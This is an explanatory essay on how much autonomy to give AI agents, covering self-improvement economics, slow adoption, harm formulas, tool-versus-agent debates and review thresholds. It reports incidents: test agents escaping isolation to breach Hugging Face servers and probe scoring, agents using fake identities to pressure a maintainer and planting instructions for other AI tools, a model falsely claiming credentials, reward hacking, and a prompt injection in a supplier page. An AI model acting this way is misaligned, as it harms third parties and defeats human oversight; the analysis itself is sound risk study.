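A company could double its pace once by adopting agents and then continue at the new speed. With a much stronger multiplier, progress would keep accelerating even if the company added no people or computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this would happen.

Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same capabilities with less training compute. By one measure, the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Past discoveries can make further improvements easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research.

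The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

*effect of past discoveries + (effect of efficiency on AI capabilities × effect of capabilities on research) > 1*

A feedback loop can exist without leading to an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of past discoveries is 0.4, the effect of efficiency on capabilities is 0.8 and the effect of capabilities on research is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so a 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by only 0.8%, and the growth rate gradually falls. If AI became twice as helpful to research, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would rise instead.

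Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%. Over ten points, gains of 9% would multiply productivity by about 2.4, and gains of 15% by about 4.

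They conclude that AI research isn't in a self-sustaining acceleration, but don't rule one out in the near future because the return seems to be rising. The 9% figure also relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. If they overestimate this, as the developers in METR's first trial did, the real return is lower and the threshold is further away.

METR's later finding that the pace had doubled is consistent with this. Anthropic's computing power and other inputs could keep growing while METR measured the company's progress, but Cunningham and colleagues ask what would happen if such inputs stopped growing. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. However, it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

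Several shortages could weaken the loop. Agents might write experiments faster than the company has chips to run them, or propose many ideas but lack the judgement to choose good ones. High-quality data could also run short. Autonomy would ease a shortage of people to supervise the work, but it could make the chip shortage worse if agents start more experiments.

Even a strong loop inside AI companies might have a limited effect elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI benchmarks, from the broad capabilities that most economically valuable work requires. Models could keep getting better at finding faster training methods without becoming much better at running a hospital or settling an insurance claim.

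### Slow institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more general argument against rapid effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but organisations have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and satisfy regulators, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic transformation to take decades.

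Their main historical comparison is electricity. For decades after the first power stations opened, factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when owners rebuilt factories around the new technology, placing small motors where the work needed them. According to Tritsaris (2025), in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth*, Ford's moving assembly line of 1913 depended on this kind of freedom to arrange machines and cut the time to build a vehicle by a factor of five to ten.

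On this view, autonomy isn't simply a multiplier, because institutions decide how much of it to allow, and they tend to allow less where mistakes are more serious. ExxonMobil, for example, lets its review system only advise. The company might not let even a more capable agent do more until it has years of evidence that the agent is safe, and it can't get that evidence much faster by adding computing power.

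For routine office work, agents may need less reorganisation than electric motors did. An agent that can read email, use ordinary software and follow written instructions could plausibly take over a remote worker's routine tasks without the company rebuilding anything. But an agent that is new to a company would often lack the kind of unwritten knowledge that the engineer at Itaú Unibanco relied on.

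New companies could also avoid the problem by designing their work around agents from the start. They could grow faster than established companies can change, at least in markets where customers switch easily. But in medicine, banking and law, new companies have to follow the same rules as old ones, and customers may be slower to trust them.

The early data partly support each side. AI companies' revenue is growing very quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that organisations are barely changing. But Anthropic found in its September 2025 figures that use of Claude, like that of earlier technologies, is geographically concentrated and closely follows national income. Singapore's use was 4.6 times what would be expected from its working-age population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times.

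AI research is the best counterexample to slow diffusion. At Anthropic, the share of the work led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter in six months. But the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in AI research, because the company that decides how much freedom to give the agents also built them, employs their supervisors and can undo many of their mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code. A hospital that wants an agent to change patients' prescriptions has none of these advantages.

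## How autonomy enlarges errors, misuse and other harms

An agent that could change prescriptions without waiting for a doctor might correct thousands of wrong doses, or introduce thousands. Autonomy multiplies whatever an agent does, good or bad. For errors, a simple formula gives the expected harm:

*expected harm = actions × error rate × chance the error is missed × cost of a missed error*

Suppose a company uses agents to update customers' accounts, and a person approves every change. The agents make 50 changes a day and get 1% wrong, an average of 0.5 errors a day. The company then buys better agents and lets them make changes without approval. They get only 0.1% wrong, but they make 50,000 changes a day, so they average 50 errors a day.

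If the person missed 20% of errors, an automated check misses 50%, and each missed error costs $100, the expected harm rises from $10 to $2,500 a day, but the expected harm per change falls from 20 cents to 5 cents. If each change is worth $1 to the company, autonomy raises its net daily gain from $40 to $47,500.

If a missed error costs $3,000 instead of $100, the company loses $250 a day with the supervised agents and $25,000 with the autonomous ones, even though the autonomous agents do less harm per change. If customers bear that cost, though, the company still gains $1 per change and has little reason to stop using the agents.

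Autonomy also makes errors harder to catch in time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites the international scientific consensus that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail.

### Mistakes nobody can undo

If an action can be reversed, checking it afterwards can still prevent lasting harm. Suppose someone reviews the day's 50,000 account changes overnight and finds 45 of the 50 errors. The company can correct those 45, so only five do lasting harm. If the agents were sending payments that nobody could recover, the same review would prevent none of the harm. For irreversible actions, the formula therefore counts only checks made before the agent acts.

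This is why Shavit and colleagues think some decisions, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate even if the chance of a mistake is small. They also suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

Turning an agent off doesn't always help either. In one of their examples, an agent arranging a meeting for five people has invited two of them when the user stops it. Those two will turn up for a meeting that isn't happening unless the agent has prepared a message to warn them.

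### Harm without a malfunction

The formula also assumes that someone could recognise each error. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argue in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* that agentic systems can also do harm without any bug.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact, the closest of the four to autonomy, is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a person in between. Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if it were built to achieve a measurable objective. Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

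Underspecification, which leaves a system to choose its own method, makes the benefits hard to separate from the harms. The system can search through more solutions, including some that no person would have found. Chan and colleagues give the example of a strange-looking move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in its 2016 victory over the champion Lee Sedol. The same freedom let another program, trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, get a high score by driving in circles forever instead of finishing the race.

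Chan and colleagues expect several kinds of harm, including some that are delayed and spread across society, because each decision looks harmless but together they do damage. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Someone checking its recommendations one at a time might have found nothing wrong.

Agents could also weaken people's collective control over their societies. Organisations might hand over important functions to agents one by one, each judging that its own decision carries too little risk to justify holding back. Or power might concentrate further in the companies that can afford to build the most capable systems.

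Other harms may be hard to identify in advance. For example, an agent might seek money or influence because both are useful for almost any goal. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which more of a certain kind of training made a language model more likely to express such goals, but they caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

Much of this evidence was indirect. Rent-setting algorithms and social media feeds have far less freedom than current agents, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on social media is mixed. These cases show that automated decisions can do widespread harm, but not that agenticness makes the harm worse. Chan and colleagues' prediction depends more on incentives. Agents need less human labour and may find better solutions, so companies and armed forces have reasons to give them more to do before they are reliable.

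Some critics object that calling software an "agent" draws attention away from the people responsible for it. Chan and colleagues reply that people can still be held responsible for software called an agent, just as the law can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

### Accidents, unauthorised actions and misuse

Incidents in 2025 and 2026 provide more direct evidence, but their causes differ. In an accident, the agent tries to do what the user wants and gets it wrong, such as by buying a plane ticket to Japan instead of cake ingredients. In unauthorised pursuit of a goal, the agent tries to complete a legitimate task by doing things nobody permitted. In misuse, the user wants to do harm and the agent complies.

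Improvements to an agent can reduce some harms and increase others. A more reliable agent causes fewer accidents but is more dangerous when misused. Greater persistence helps an agent finish difficult tasks, but it may also lead the agent to try things its users would have forbidden.

The largest known case of unauthorised pursuit happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained access to credentials and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they also used four accounts on other services. Hugging Face's *Security incident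 disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets.

The test called for the agents to attack computer systems, but not those of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI initially thought the agents wanted the test's solutions, but METR, which reviewed their behaviour, later concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scoring worked. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

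Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

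In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour.

The clearest case of misuse is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. People who make so few decisions can run several intrusions at once, just as a developer can direct several coding agents.

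Claude also made mistakes during the campaign, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic saw these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more reliable agent would have made fewer of them, leaving the targets less protected.

#### What the tests leave uncertain

The two incidents during tests don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because OpenAI and AISI had deliberately removed safeguards that the public versions of the models have. AISI had also left internet access open, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Some agents acted the same way with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain what happened. AISI can't yet tell how far the agents understood that the people and organisations were real.

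Even for similar tests, 10 runs in 122 is a poor estimate of the risk because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents found and used accounts it left behind.

But real organisations were affected, and AI companies will keep running tests like these. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. AISI concludes that harm may come from capable agents inside research organisations as well as from people who misuse public models.

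### Attack and defence

Shavit and colleagues expect widespread use of agents to have four indirect effects: a shift in the balance between attack and defence, failures that affect many agents at once, races to adopt agents too early, and the displacement of workers.

Their example of how the balance could change is computer security. The people who monitor networks and respond to attacks can keep up partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. If agents made attacks much cheaper but did little to help with monitoring, computer systems would become less secure. If agents helped more with monitoring and response, defence would become easier.

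The Hugging Face intrusion shows both effects. The company's logs contained more than 17,000 events. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 18 eight-hour days to read them. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the logs and finished in hours, and it says the work would usually take days. AI had also helped to detect the intrusion.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company instead ran an openly available model on its own computers. The attacking agents had no such restriction. Safeguards on public models can therefore hinder defenders in an emergency, though Hugging Face says this isn't an argument against having them.

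One incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. Hugging Face's defence stopped the intrusion, but only after the agents had reached internal data. Agents are also a new target for attackers. The agent in AISI's test tried to plant instructions that other people's AI coding tools might follow.

### When many agents fail together

The company in the first example had 50 errors a day from 50,000 account changes. If the errors are independent, it will have between 30 and 70 errors almost every day, and it can hire enough staff to fix them.

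Now suppose the agents are copies of one model with a shared flaw. On 999 days out of 1,000 they make no errors, but on the remaining day something triggers the flaw and every change is wrong. The average is still 50 errors a day, but all 50,000 fall on one day. The expected number of errors is the same in both cases, so the formula doesn't show this difference.

Shavit and colleagues describe a chatbot that handles loan applications and normally fails 1% of the time, with a few employees to deal with those cases. If a shared fault makes it fail 100% of the time, the employees have 100 times as much work and lending stops. Because this almost never happens, an employee will find it hard to justify the cost of more backup staff. The people who could have taken over may also lose their skills once agents do all the routine work.

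Checks on an agent can also share its flaws. Suppose a monitoring system misses 10% of errors in tests, but in actual use half of all errors come from a flaw it shares with the agent, and it misses all of those. If it still misses 10% of the rest, it misses 55% of errors overall. The risk is greatest when the monitor and the agent use the same model, because an attack that hijacks one may hijack the other.

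Agents can also pass failures on to each other. According to METR, the agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A developer who treated the agents as 1,200 independent trials would have greatly underestimated the chance that hundreds of them would misbehave at once.

### Races to adopt agents

A company may give agents too much freedom because it fears that a competitor will. Suppose two software companies each decide whether to review the code their agents write. If only one skips review, it takes $5 million of business from the other but loses $2 million to security flaws.

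| | Rival reviews | Rival skips review |
|---|---|---|
| Company reviews | $0 | −$5 million |
| Company skips review | +$3 million | −$2 million |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by skipping review. The rival is in the same position, so both skip it and both lose $2 million, though they would have lost nothing if both had kept it. Shavit and colleagues describe this kind of race, without the numbers. They also warn that price competition could lead companies to cut back on monitoring, because having the same model check everything an agent writes could double running costs.

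The evidence for such races is mixed. Human review fell at the software company that set out to double its pull requests, which fits the prediction, but the pressure came from an internal target and not necessarily from competitors. OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model after the Hugging Face incident, so companies under strong competitive pressure do sometimes slow down.

### Young workers' jobs

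Shavit and colleagues expect agents to affect jobs more than earlier AI did, because agents can adapt to unexpected conditions and gather the context they need. More work then becomes routine enough to automate. Some workers may lose their jobs, and others may have less bargaining power because their skills are no longer rare. Agents might also help people learn new skills or give small firms expertise they couldn't previously afford.

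Most of the concern so far is about people starting their careers, whose tasks are often the easiest to hand over to AI. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used US payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. They found no similar decline among older workers in the same occupations.

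The same year, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the US labour market as a whole since the release of ChatGPT. Both results can be true, because young people in highly exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce, so even a large change for them would hardly show in national figures.

The cause of the decline is harder to establish, because interest rates rose and technology companies cut back on hiring at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firms, and the decline remained. They also found that it was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, with no such decline where people mostly use it to assist their own work.

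## Whether the benefits require autonomy: advisory tools compared with agents

An AI system that only gives advice can't buy a plane ticket, change a customer's account or break into a company's servers. If such systems could provide most of the benefits of agents, people would have little reason to accept the extra risk of using agents. Researchers were arguing about this in 2012, long before language models could use tools.

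Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. An advisory tool reads the code and error records that a developer gives it, suggests a cause and writes a fix, which the developer can test and install. An agent does all of this itself, including changing the live shop.

### Tools that stop before acting

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a review of a charity that worked on the dangers of AI far more intelligent than people. In the review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he suggested that even very advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore.

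Karnofsky describes tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would do best on some measure, given their data. A tool then explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain. Karnofsky thought this was usually possible because nearly all existing software could run as a tool.

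For the double charges, a tool would list possible corrections and their likely effects. It might rank a bad correction first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deliberate deception, because the tool isn't instructed to get its plan adopted.

This depends on people understanding the explanation well enough to reject a bad plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky responded for the charity in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways in which a tool would be similarly hard to specify and make safe. One such difficulty arises in the shop, where a correction might affect refunds, tax records and stock levels, and a useful summary has to leave most of that out. To choose what to leave out, the tool, like an agent, needs a good idea of what the developer cares about.

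A tool may also lack the data to answer well. Karnofsky answered that it could explain what further data it needed and why, or collect some itself from a fixed list of safe sources. People could stop reviewing particular steps once experience showed that they worked. The tool would gain some autonomy, but only where people had tested it.

### The cost of waiting for a person

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argued that agents would outcompete tools economically because a tool has to wait for a person.

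Suppose finding the cause of the double charges takes 12 tests, each depending on the result of the last. The AI needs 2 minutes to choose and interpret a test. A developer needs 10 minutes to notice the request, run the test and report the result. With an adviser, the search takes 144 minutes. An agent that can run the tests almost instantly needs 24 minutes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the agent finishes in under 3 minutes, but the search with an adviser still takes about two hours.

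Most of this gain doesn't require giving the AI control of the live shop, though. If it can run tests on a copy and the developer spends 10 minutes installing the final correction, the job takes 34 minutes.

Gwern also argued that agents would become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose what data to collect, how long to work on a problem and when to consult outside software. It can also help design and train AI systems, including itself. The earlier museum search is a small example. But an AI system can control its own search and still leave every consequential decision to a person. Language models also get much of their knowledge by learning to predict existing text, without choosing what to read.

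Gwern concluded that a world of tools would be unstable, because anyone who switched to agents would gain an advantage. Karnofsky had already considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, and thought this called for security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. The economic argument also assumes that the time an agent saves is worth more than the harm its mistakes do. ExxonMobil's decision to limit its review system to giving advice suggests that this isn't always true.

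### Bounded services

Another option is to let the system act but limit its task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI provides a very wide range of services, each with a bounded job. Its main example, translation, shows that a system can have broad knowledge without broad goals. A superb translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it still takes in one text and returns another.

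In the shop, one service could find the cause of the double charges, another could write a correction and a third could test it. Each would stop after producing its output. Drexler treats agents as one kind of product and accepts that people will want systems that plan and act. He doubts that they need a single general agent that keeps redesigning itself, because separate services could improve AI.

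Drexler expects competition to push people to hand over tactical control more than strategic decisions, because speed matters in tactical control. If double charges returned at 3 a.m., a monitoring service could switch off card payments within seconds. The owner can take time to read advice and think before deciding whether to replace the whole payment system.

The difficulty is connecting the services. If a developer carries each output to the next service, the delay returns, but if software does it, the combination may behave much like an agent. Drexler himself says the conditions for preventing agent-like behavior need further study.

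Services that only advise can also do harm, especially if developers train them to produce advice that people accept. Drexler argues that developers can instead optimise advice for how well things would go if the client followed it. He also warns that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons.

### An AI scientist that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that people could permanently lose control of agents more capable than themselves. They don't know how likely this is, but they argue that the possible harm is severe enough to justify looking for another way to get the benefits.

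The proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain its data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a developer asked why some customers were charged twice, it might put a 70% chance on two servers processing the same payment, 20% on customers' browsers sending the request twice and 10% on something else. It could then suggest the test that would best distinguish these explanations, and the developer would run it.

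Even a prediction can change what happens, as when an election forecast affects how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking the system what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. The system would then have no opportunity to make its own forecasts come true.

The proposed Scientist AI would have three uses: helping human scientists, supporting safer research into more capable AI, and checking the actions of agents. In the shop, an agent might propose a correction, and the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the correction would cancel genuine payments. If that probability was above a limit people had set, the system would block the correction.

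The use as a check allows for the possibility that people will build agents anyway. It also depends heavily on accurate probabilities, particularly for rare disasters with few past examples. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make the system both safer and more accurate, because it brings the system closer to the single best solution to its training. This is a research plan, so the claim still needs testing on a working system about as capable as today's agents.

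### Agents that stay within limits

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed agent products and research and concluded that risks to people grow as users give up more control. They oppose only full autonomy, and think that systems with some human control offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

Some risks in their analysis exist at every level of autonomy. For example, a language model can be wrong even when it only answers a question. Autonomy makes such errors worse because the model may use the wrong answer to choose a tool and then build further steps on the result. Autonomy can also increase both benefits and risks, because an agent that needs less guidance can help its user more but might also replace an employee.

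The analysis is qualitative, so it can't show how quickly the risks rise compared with the benefits. A more reliable agent could do less harm per task even with more freedom, as in the earlier example of account changes.

The proposed ban is also unclear about which agents it would cover. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but their scale puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level. An agent that repairs a copy of the shop inside a locked test environment would therefore be fully autonomous on the scale but not under the narrower definition. The narrower definition seems more useful, as long as the limits hold. Such limits can fail, as they did when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face.

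### Who gains from advice and who gains from agents

Autonomy may also affect who benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) studies this with an economic model in which people differ in knowledge, measured by the share of problems they can solve alone.

In the model, a worker takes on a job, faces one problem and completes the job only if someone solves it. A worker who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver". Each question takes a fixed amount of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. Solvers therefore spend their time on hard problems while workers handle the rest.

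All the AI systems have the same knowledge. Autonomous systems can do jobs and answer questions, while advisory systems can only answer questions. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, but there are always more jobs than people and AI can do together. Firms compete until they make no profit.

Suppose AI can solve 85% of problems, knowledge is spread evenly across the population, and answering a question takes half as long as doing a job. A person who can't solve any problems has to ask about every job, so one AI solver can support two such workers. Together the two workers complete 1.7 jobs on average.

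If the AI is autonomous, it could have completed 0.85 of a job by itself in that time, so the owner of the computing power charges 0.85 for it. The workers share the remaining 0.85 and get about 0.43 each. If the AI can only advise, there is more computing power than anyone can use, so its price falls to zero and the workers keep all 1.7, or 0.85 each.

An expert who can solve every problem prefers autonomous AI to advisory AI. AI workers need help with only 15% of their jobs, so the expert can support about 13.3 of them. Together they complete 13.3 jobs, and their computing power costs as much as 11.3 jobs are worth, which leaves the expert the value of 2 jobs. Advisory AI can't do this routine work, and it competes with the expert because human workers can get good answers from it instead.

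Ide and Talamàs's equations give these incomes for the two people, measured in completed jobs:

| Person's knowledge | No AI | Advisory AI | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Solves every problem alone | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In the model, total output is higher with autonomous AI than with advisory AI because firms can use computing power that would otherwise sit idle. This result almost follows from the assumption that firms can do everything with autonomous AI that they could do with advisory AI, and more. Some of the extra output goes to whoever owns the computing power. A failed job in the model merely produces nothing. This leaves out the main risk of autonomy, which is that a failure can do harm, such as destroying a customer's data or sending money to the wrong person.

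#### When the result changes

In this example, autonomous AI slightly helps the person with the least knowledge, because it gives good answers. If it could solve only 42.5% of problems, that person would be worse off, because the best human solvers would switch to supporting AI workers and leave the least knowledgeable people with weaker help.

Weak advisory AI has no effect because nobody would use it. In this example, if it could solve less than about 36% of problems, even the least knowledgeable workers would earn more by asking a person.

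The assumption that there are always more jobs matters too. If computing power became so plentiful that there weren't enough jobs, autonomous AI would leave everyone less knowledgeable than it unemployed. And if the AI could solve every problem, the most knowledgeable people would lose income as well.

Ide and Talamàs think the difference between advice and autonomy could explain some apparently conflicting evidence. In one study, an AI adviser made less skilled customer support staff much more productive but had little effect on experienced staff. Yet after the release of ChatGPT, job advertisements for entry-level office work fell while those for executives rose. Their model fits both findings if employers saw AI partly as a replacement for junior staff. But the advertisements don't show how firms used AI, and other economic changes could have affected how many jobs were advertised.

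#### An estimate of the lost output

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much growth an economy might give up by limiting AI to tools. In its "Tool World", AI makes people more productive. In its "Agent World", AI can also replace them as workers and researchers, and output is

*capital^α × [technology × (human workers + ω × AI agents)]^(1 − α)*

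Here α is capital's share of income, about a third, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace. Tool World has no agents. If Agent World had as many agents as human workers, and the agents were as productive as the humans, its output would be 59% higher than Tool World's with the same capital and technology.

In simulations from 2025 to 2045, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its economy ended up about 3.6 times as large. Some extreme results raise these averages. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points a year, which would make the economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years.

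These figures assume that agents are safe and that the economy adapts to them without friction. Sytsma also assumes that human population growth limits how fast Tool World can grow, so its slower growth is expected. The largest gains came when agents made up at least 90% of researchers, while shares of 10% to 50% added little. Most of the estimated advantage therefore depends on agents replacing people much more completely than today's agents can.

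Sytsma also estimates that to make up for the lost growth, Tool World would need other benefits, such as greater safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP over the whole period.

### Which benefits need independent action

Advice is enough when one good answer supports a large decision and a person can act on it quickly. An oil company choosing where to drill a $50 million well loses almost nothing if an engineer spends a day considering the AI's recommendation. Advice is also enough for many medical second opinions, translations and scientific hypotheses. Acting on the answer may be expensive or slow, but a person or machine would have to do it anyway.

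Independent action matters more when there are many small decisions. Suppose a shop wants to correct 50,000 product descriptions, and each correction is worth 20 cents to the shop. If an employee paid $30 an hour takes a minute to approve each one, the approvals cost $25,000, but the corrections are worth only $10,000. The employee could check a sample and accept the rest together, but then nobody would have reviewed most of the changes.

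Some actions also lose their value if delayed. A service that blocks an attack or stops double charges needs to act before a person can read its advice. The benefit of scale also largely depends on agents working unattended, although the measured gains in finished software have so far been much smaller than the gains in code written.

Better results usually need something between an advisory tool and a fully autonomous agent. The AI has to try things and see what happens, but it can often do so on a copy of a program or in a simulation. People can therefore let it experiment without letting it change the real world, and much of the quality benefit comes from experimenting. This works less well for tasks such as negotiating with a supplier, because the AI can't learn how the supplier will respond without contacting them.

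### Turning an adviser into an agent

Turning an adviser into an agent can take very little code. In Mitchell and colleagues' sample code, the simplest system has one line that displays the model's answer. A multi-step agent has a two-line loop that carries out the next step for as long as the model's output indicates that it should continue. A developer could turn the shop's adviser into an agent by adding a similar loop and giving the model the password to the payment system.

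A model that explains faults well may still be a poor agent, because it may repeat failed tests or lose track of a long job. Gwern thinks reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, is the least bad way to learn to control something complex. A developer could therefore make an adviser harder to turn into an agent by not training it to act. But companies already use the same models for chat and for agents, so many advisers have already had that training.

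An advisory tool might even recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical tool that has to find the best plan using its owner's resources, which include the tool itself. If a shop owner asks for the cheapest way to prevent double charges, the best plan may be to let the AI monitor and repair the checkout all night. The AI could suggest this simply because it costs less than a night shift, even if it has no desire for freedom.

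People can also turn an advisory tool into something close to an agent without changing the software. If the developer installs every correction without reading it, the tool has almost as much influence over the shop as an agent would, though its corrections take effect later.

The safeguards that Bengio and colleagues propose are meant to stop a system from developing its own goals, but they wouldn't necessarily stop someone from repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to succeed and connecting the answers to software that acts on them. A company can make this harder by keeping the model on its own computers and restricting how customers use it. If it releases the model for anyone to download, other people can connect it to such software themselves.

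## Calculating how much autonomy to grant

Between a pure adviser and an unsupervised agent, a company can have people approve some of an agent's actions and let the agent take the rest alone. For a single action, the rule is simple. A person should review it if

*share of errors the reviewer catches × expected harm > cost of review*

Suppose a shop's agent is about to issue a refund. The refund has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong refund costs the shop $200, so the expected harm without review is $4. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors prevents $2.80 of that harm on average. If the review takes two minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour, it costs $1 and is worth doing. If a wrong refund cost $50, the review would prevent only 70 cents of harm, and the shop should let the agent issue the refund without review.

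### When errors spread

This rule treats each action separately, but an agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, imagine a purchasing agent that can spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page includes an instruction for the agent to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and pays 20% above the market price on 40 orders before the monthly review. If every order were at the limit, the company would overpay by about 333,000 rupees, and a careful check of the first order could have prevented nearly all of that loss.

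To allow for this, they propose a model in which harm rises faster than the share of actions that nobody reviews. The average cost per action is

*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)*

- *a* is the share of actions the agent takes without review, from 0 (a person reviews everything) to 1 (nobody reviews anything).
- *c* is the cost of reviewing one action.
- *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action when almost all the others get a review.
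- *b* is how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If *b* is 1.5 and nobody reviews anything, each action does 2.5 times as much harm as *h*.

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. To find the cheapest share, take the derivative of T, which is −c + h + 2bha, and set it to zero. This gives

*a\* = (c − h) / (2bh)*

If *h* is greater than *c*, the result is negative and the company should review everything. If *h* is less than *c*/(1 + 2*b*), the result is above 1 and the company should review nothing. When *b* is 1.5, this second case applies if the harm is less than a quarter of the review cost.

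The formula contains a 2 because leaving one more action unreviewed adds that action's own harm and also makes the other unreviewed actions more harmful. A manager who extended autonomy until the average harm per unreviewed action equalled the cost of review would leave twice as many actions unreviewed as they should.

The table shows the model's low-, medium- and high-stakes cases, with a review cost of $1 and *b* set to 1.5. In the book's high-stakes case, the harm only has to exceed the review cost, so the $1.50 is an example value.

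| Stakes | Harm per unreviewed action (h) | Best share unreviewed | Cost at best share | Cost if all reviewed | Cost if none reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.30 | 78% | $0.73 | $1.00 | $0.75 |
| Medium | $0.80 | 8% | $0.99 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| High | $1.50 | 0% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $3.75 |

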